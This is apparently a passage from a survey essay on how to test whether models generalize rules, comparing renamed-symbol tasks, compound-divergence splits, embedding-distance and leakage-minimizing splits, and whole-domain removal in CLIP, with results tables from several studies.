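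GPT-4.1 scored 0.441 without access to the rules. Sathi and Tiwari conclude that its prior knowledge conflicts with the invented physics, which may be true. But no model could be expected to beat chance on rules it had never been given, so the score doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 follows them. It does show that the answers can't be guessed from ordinary knowledge.

Sathi and Tiwari then trained small language models on the text. The best versions gained between 0.18 and 0.26 both on 70 scenes from the training text and on 183 new ones, and the two groups differed by at most 0.05. Memorizing the scenes would have helped only with those from the training text.

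However, the new scenes still use the same nine colours, five shapes, three sizes, three textures and five spatial relations as the training text, so no primitive is held out. The correct order also depends partly on how dangerous each object is by itself. A model that had learned roughly how to rank colours and shapes could get many pairs right without working out how the objects affect one another. ORDER rules out earlier exposure to the rules, but its new scenes test little more than Hadley's weak systematicity.

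### What else changes with the names

A drop in performance after renaming measures the effect of lost similarity only if renaming made nothing else harder. An unfamiliar string usually breaks into more tokens than a common word, which makes the prompt longer and gives the model more to reproduce exactly. The new names may also look alike or suggest the wrong meaning, and the model may need more reasoning than its token limit allows. QwQ-32B had a limit of 24,576 tokens, and its successful solutions to Mystery puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000, so it may have failed some puzzles because it ran out of tokens.

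*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests whether models can predict the state of a program in which characters from an ancient alphabet replace the language's symbols. Switching to unfamiliar symbols that are each a single token did not help GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, or from 21.8% to 19.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. Splitting symbols into several tokens is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its failure. But on COGS, T5 did worse with single new tokens than with strings of fragments, so a single token isn't necessarily easier to handle.

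Obadinma and Zhu found that neither length nor the improbability of the text was the main reason the names they used caused failures.

In another control, described in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced increasing shares of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40% of the problems. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length, so the drop can't come from harder planning. Debnath and colleagues attribute all of it to the names' lost meaning. But the model's extra failures were malformed or impossible actions, and the researchers counted any misspelled name as a failure, so some of the drop may reflect trouble with writing nonsense words. The sample is also small, and the difference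 between replacing none of the names and replacing all of them is only 11 problems.

Translating the names back can show whether a model fails to understand the renamed rules or fails to plan with them. When Valmeekam and colleagues included the translation in a Mystery Blocksworld prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles, compared with about 35% of the plain ones. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out an ordinary name for each term from the rules, then rewrote the puzzles with its answers. It recovered most of the meanings, even for the names it had failed to plan with, and solved most of the rewritten puzzles. It could therefore extract the meanings from the prompt when that was its only task, but failed when it had to plan in the misleading words.

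This is strong evidence that the misleading names interfered with an ability the model had, so a low score on renamed puzzles doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the rule. The tasks are common, though, and DeepSeek-R1 may have recovered some of the names by recognizing the tasks.

People may also find strange names harder. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), people correctly predicted a program's output 40% of the time with the original variable names. Accuracy was 1.8 points lower with new names and 2.4 points lower with misleading ones. The study had 600 answers in total, so differences that small could be chance, but a drop as large as o1-preview's would have been obvious. However, renaming variables leaves a programming language's keywords intact, while Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions themselves, so a fair comparison would give people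 and models the same renamed puzzles.

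## Does removing near neighbours test the same thing as removing a whole domain?

Renaming the words in a task changes the test items. Researchers can instead keep the items and change which ones they leave out of training. They have left out particular combinations of words, regions of the embedding space and entire styles of image. Scores fall in each case, but not always for the same reason.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

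*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to split a dataset without holding out any words. It calls the basic parts of an example atoms and the combinations of those parts compounds. Training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test has "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Both sets use the same atoms (names, verbs and question forms) equally often but combine them into different compounds.

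To measure the difference, let *p*ₖ be the share of compound *k* among all the compounds in training, and *q*ₖ its share in the test. The compound divergence is

$$D_C=1-\sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. The atom divergence, *D*_A, is the same formula applied to atoms, with both exponents set to 0.5.

The uneven exponents make *D*_C depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one makes up 90% of the test set. *D*_C is 0.15 if that compound makes up 10% of the training set, but 0.87 if it never appears there.

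Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a dataset they built. It contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query. Because 443 rules generate the whole dataset, they could treat each rule as an atom and count the combinations exactly. Their algorithm adds examples one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each so that *D*_C approaches a target while *D*_A stays at or below 0.02. The highest *D*_C they reached was about 0.7. They split SCAN the same way.

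| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, highest divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, highest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97% | 15% | 100% | 6% |
| Transformer | 99% | 18% | 100% | 1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98% | 19% | 100% | 1% |

A typical error was to leave out part of the question, as when the best network ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" The test questions were also somewhat longer than the training questions, but across splits of CFQ, differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls as divergence increases for networks designed to generalize compositionally.

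These networks are now very old and had no pretraining. But in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, even the pretrained T5 scored only 11% to 34% on the three SCAN splits with the highest divergence, although it did very well on the "jump" split. T5 could therefore pass a held-out-word test and still fail often when every word was familiar.

Compound divergence removes the held-out word but does not control for similarity, because its formula treats two compounds as either the same or different. If training has "walk around left" but not "run around left", the second counts as entirely new, even though the similarity of the two verbs might help the network with it.

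### Holding out a region of the embedding space

To remove similar items as well, one can measure distances between items and withhold everything in one area. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, did this for models that detect hate speech in social media posts. Their harder method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the task and record the vector it produces for each post.
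2. Group the vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre.
3. Put the cluster that lies farthest from the others into the test set. Add the clusters nearest to it, and then single posts if necessary, until the test set has 10% of the data.
4. Train new models on the rest.

The test set must also have the same proportions of hateful and other posts as the training set. In an easier method, Züfle and colleagues chose whole clusters that met these size requirements, regardless of where the clusters lay.

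The scores are F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and wrongly flags few others. On Reddit posts, four models scored about 82% with a random split but mostly between 0% and 25% with the harder method. On a second dataset, HateXplain, scores fell by about 36 points, to the level of guessing or below.

Züfle and colleagues first set aside a random tenth of the HateXplain posts. Models trained on the new split did about as well on those posts as ordinary models did, so the training data do not explain why the split was hard. A split based on one model's vectors was also hard for the other three models.

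Distance from the training data may not explain the whole drop, though. The method probably also selects posts that are hard to classify. Fine-tuning teaches the model to separate hateful posts from the rest, so most regions of its embedding space should contain mainly one type. A test set from a single region with the usual mix of types must then include posts that the model separates poorly. In one split that Züfle and colleagues plotted, the test posts lay between the normal and the hateful ones. Vectors recorded before fine-tuning did not give comparably difficult splits, which fits this explanation.

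### One molecule or all molecules like it

Biologists face the same problem when they test models on proteins and drugs, many of which are near-copies of one another. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, state the goal as a minimization problem. Let π assign each item to training or test. The leakage of the split is the total similarity between items on opposite sides:

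$$L(\pi)=\sum_{\{x,x'\}}[\pi(x)\neq\pi(x')]\;\mathrm{sim}(x,x')$$

The bracket is 1 if the two items are on different sides and 0 otherwise. DataSAIL, their program, looks for the split with the lowest *L* that gives each side its required size. Without the size requirement, it could reach zero leakage by putting everything into training. Users can also require each class of item to keep its usual share on both sides. Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so DataSAIL finds an approximate solution by grouping the items into clusters and assigning each whole cluster to one side.

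The formula also works for words. Suppose "walk" and "run" have a similarity of 0.9, as do "look" and "watch", and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. Training on "walk" and "look" and testing on "run" and "watch" gives a leakage of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2. Training on "walk" and "run" and testing on "look" and "watch" gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Both splits withhold two verbs, but only the second withholds each verb's nearest neighbour along with it.

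Another reasonable measure, used earlier in language research, averages each test item's similarity to its single nearest training item instead of totalling its similarity to all of them. A word with one neighbour at 0.95 and 99 unrelated words at 0 has a total of 0.95, while a word with 100 neighbours at 0.1 has a total of 10. The nearest-neighbour measure better suits the argument of critics of held-out-word tests, who worry about the first word because a single close neighbour may be enough to reveal the answer. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) note in *Addendum* that the choice matters in practice when they compare DataSAIL with a published drug dataset whose split instead caps the largest similarity between any two items on different sides.

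*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* (Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina, 2026) used DataSAIL to compare withholding single items with withholding whole groups of similar ones. The models predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. The table shows results for FusionESP, one of four models retrained on each split. The score is the probability that the model ranks a true pair above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

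| Withheld from training | Score |
|---|---|
| Enzymes, by the dataset's original method | 0.955 |
| Individual enzymes | 0.968 |
| Groups of similar enzymes | 0.912 |
| Individual molecules | 0.724 |
| Groups of similar molecules | 0.550 |

FusionESP seemed to have some ability to handle new molecules, but it showed almost none when the test molecules had no close relatives in training. Tong and colleagues suspect the same pattern in language. Withholding close relatives made much less difference for enzymes, possibly because the dataset has a greater variety of them, with 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 molecules. Whether a held-out test overstates a model's ability can therefore depend on which part of the input it holds out.

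### Similar sketches, then all sketches

The most direct comparison between removing neighbours and removing a domain comes from image research, where "domain" often means a visual style. The comparison uses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits best. CLIP is much better at recognizing sketches and paintings of objects than models trained on ImageNet, a collection made up mostly of photographs. But CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of web images, which include many sketches and paintings.

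Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first removed only the web images closest to the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, measured by the cosine between embeddings, and deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than the ImageNet one. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining web images, which were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

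Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later removed the style itself from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or as ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images. This gave them 57 million images that were almost all natural. They compared CLIP trained on these with CLIP trained on 57 million random web images, after removing images whose style was mislabelled from the test sets.

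| Removed from training | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 million neighbours of the test images | ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% | 11% |
| 5.7 million neighbours of the test images | ImageNet-R (renditions) | 72.9% | 69.5% | 5% |
| Renditions and ambiguous images | Average of seven rendition tests | 39.6% | 17.8% | 55% |

The absolute accuracies in the last row aren't comparable with the others, because they come from smaller training sets and different tests. But the relative drop in that row is far larger, and it was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images.

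Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded from the first study that similarity to the test images explains little of CLIP's success. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, but CLIP still scored 45%. The second study showed why that conclusion was too broad. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the original web images and at least 6.4% after neighbours of all the test sets were removed, so most of the style remained.

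The missing renditions probably caused the whole drop in the last row, although ambiguous images, such as collages, were also removed. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, and accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

The two designs test different abilities, so the second result is not a corrected version of the first. As the first study points out, removing the neighbours of a sketched dog leaves sketches of cats and photographs of dogs in the training set. A model that recognizes the sketched dog may have combined what it learned about dogs with what it learned about sketches, which is close to what SCAN's "jump" split requires. Removing every sketch is more like removing "twice" from SCAN. The model is then tested on something it never saw in training, so a failure doesn't show that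 it can't recombine familiar parts.

For text, removing the passages closest to the test items therefore does not test whether a model can do without that whole kind of text. The semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues looked for in Olmo 3's training data correspond to the neighbours in the first study, so removing them all would still leave plenty of related material. A big drop in performance after removing a whole domain does not show that the model lacked a rule, because the removal may also have taken away the evidence for the rule. Disjoint maps avoid this problem because every map has the same directions and the same rule.

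The sizes of the drops probably don't carry over. A classifier can tell sketches from photographs by their texture, but it is much less clear what the domain of "run" would be. It could be verbs of motion or all verbs, and if it were all verbs, there would be none left to learn "twice" from. Even for images, the first study expresses doubt that anyone could define a domain fairly, and raises the question of whether tattoos count as sketches.

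### Lakes and islands

All these methods assume that only items far from the training data test whether a model has learned a rule. A small study of compass directions shows that an item worded very much like the training data can also reveal that a model hasn't learned the rule. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, fine-tuned the billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on questions from an existing benchmark with six templates.

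In the first template, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to say where the lake is. The answer is west, the opposite of the shore's direction. In the second, the walker also turns round, which doesn't change the answer. The third is about a bandstand in the middle of a park, and the fourth is about a road. In the fifth, the walker follows the east shore of an island and the model has to say where the sea is, so the answer is east. The sixth is the same as the fifth, except that the walker turns round.

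After training on the first template alone, Gemma was nearly perfect on the second, third and fourth but scored 0% on the fifth and sixth, giving the opposite of the right answer every time. The average over the five new templates was 58.73%, though none of them scored close to that. The island question shares more wording with the lake question than the bandstand question does, so a split based on shared wording could easily have treated the island question as the easier case.

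Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the model matches sentence patterns and has no real grasp of space. The result shows that it had learned to reverse the shore's direction whatever the question was about. But nothing in its fine-tuning data indicated that islands are different, so it had to rely on its knowledge of English. That knowledge was limited, since it answered only 4.38% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, whereas guessing would give 12.5%. Such a small model is also a poor guide to what leading models can do.

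The score on a held-out template also depended on which other templates were in the training data. Gemma was nearly perfect on the road template after training on lakes alone, but scored 14% after training on lakes, parks and islands. It scored 100% after training on every template except the road. Andreakis and colleagues think Gemma succeeded by accident after training on lakes alone, because it always reversed the direction, and that training on the island questions stopped it from doing so.

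They also held out single words. Gemma scored 100% on questions with "unicycling" and "perambulating", which did not appear in training, and on questions that began with "She is". These words have no effect on the answer, so the model could ignore them. When Andreakis and colleagues withheld "north-east" and "south-west" from the training questions, accuracy on questions with those words fell to 33%. A perfect score on questions with a held-out word is therefore weak evidence of generalization unless the answer depends on that word.

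### Do different splits rank models alike?

If all these splits measured one ability, they should at least rank models similarly. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* tested this with six models on 18 splits of four datasets (SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider). GeoQuery and Spider consist of questions that people wrote for databases. The study measured agreement between splits with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two splits put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

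The average correlation between two splits was 0.22. Repeating the same test with different random seeds gave a correlation of 0.76, so that is roughly the highest correlation to expect between two different splits. Of the 153 pairs of splits, 10 reached 0.7.

Different kinds of split made from the same dataset correlated slightly more (0.38 on average) than the same kind of split made from different datasets (0.32). With only six models, this difference is weak evidence, but it casts doubt on the idea that a type of split measures the same thing in every dataset. For instance, splits that test on longer examples than those in training had an average correlation of only 0.16 across the datasets.

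The choice of words also mattered. When the researchers replaced words with invented strings, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.54 to 0.69 on COGS and GeoQuery, but at only 0.23 to 0.29 on SCAN's "turn left" split. On SCAN, therefore, replacing the words changed the ranking more than changing the kind of split usually did within a dataset. Only the pretrained models lost accuracy, as Kim and colleagues' argument about lexical exposure predicts.

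### Scores at every distance

A split can also be too hard. Joeres and colleagues warn that DataSAIL gives "overly pessimistic results" if the model will be used on data that resemble its training data. Züfle and colleagues say that random splits often overestimate real-world performance and that their own splits probably underestimate it, so they recommend theirs for research, not for predicting that performance. The most distant items may also be rare, badly written or wrongly labelled, and a model could fail on them for those reasons even if it had learned the rule.

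Researchers can report accuracy at several distances instead of picking one. Keysers and colleagues did this with splits spaced 0.1 apart in compound divergence. On SCAN, their networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and fell beyond it. Neither the random split nor the hardest one could have shown this pattern. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues also plot their models' scores as leakage falls.

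Plotting accuracy against distance from the training data helps distinguish applying a rule from copying. A model that applies a rule should do about equally well at every distance, while one that copies from nearby training examples should do worse as they get farther away. But accuracy could also fall because distant items are harder for other reasons. In the first CLIP study, accuracy was 35% for sketches with no similar image in the training data and up to 69% for sketches with a duplicate there. However, a sketch with many copies on the web may also be typical and easy to recognize. Deleting the neighbours and retraining lowered accuracy by only about five points, so the slope may partly reflect which sketches are easy.

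A researcher could hold out several dozen verbs at different embedding distances from the training verbs, match them for frequency and length, and plot accuracy against each verb's cosine similarity to the nearest trained verb. The set should include some close neighbours that follow a different rule from the trained verbs they resemble, because a model that copies from similar words would fail on those however near they are.
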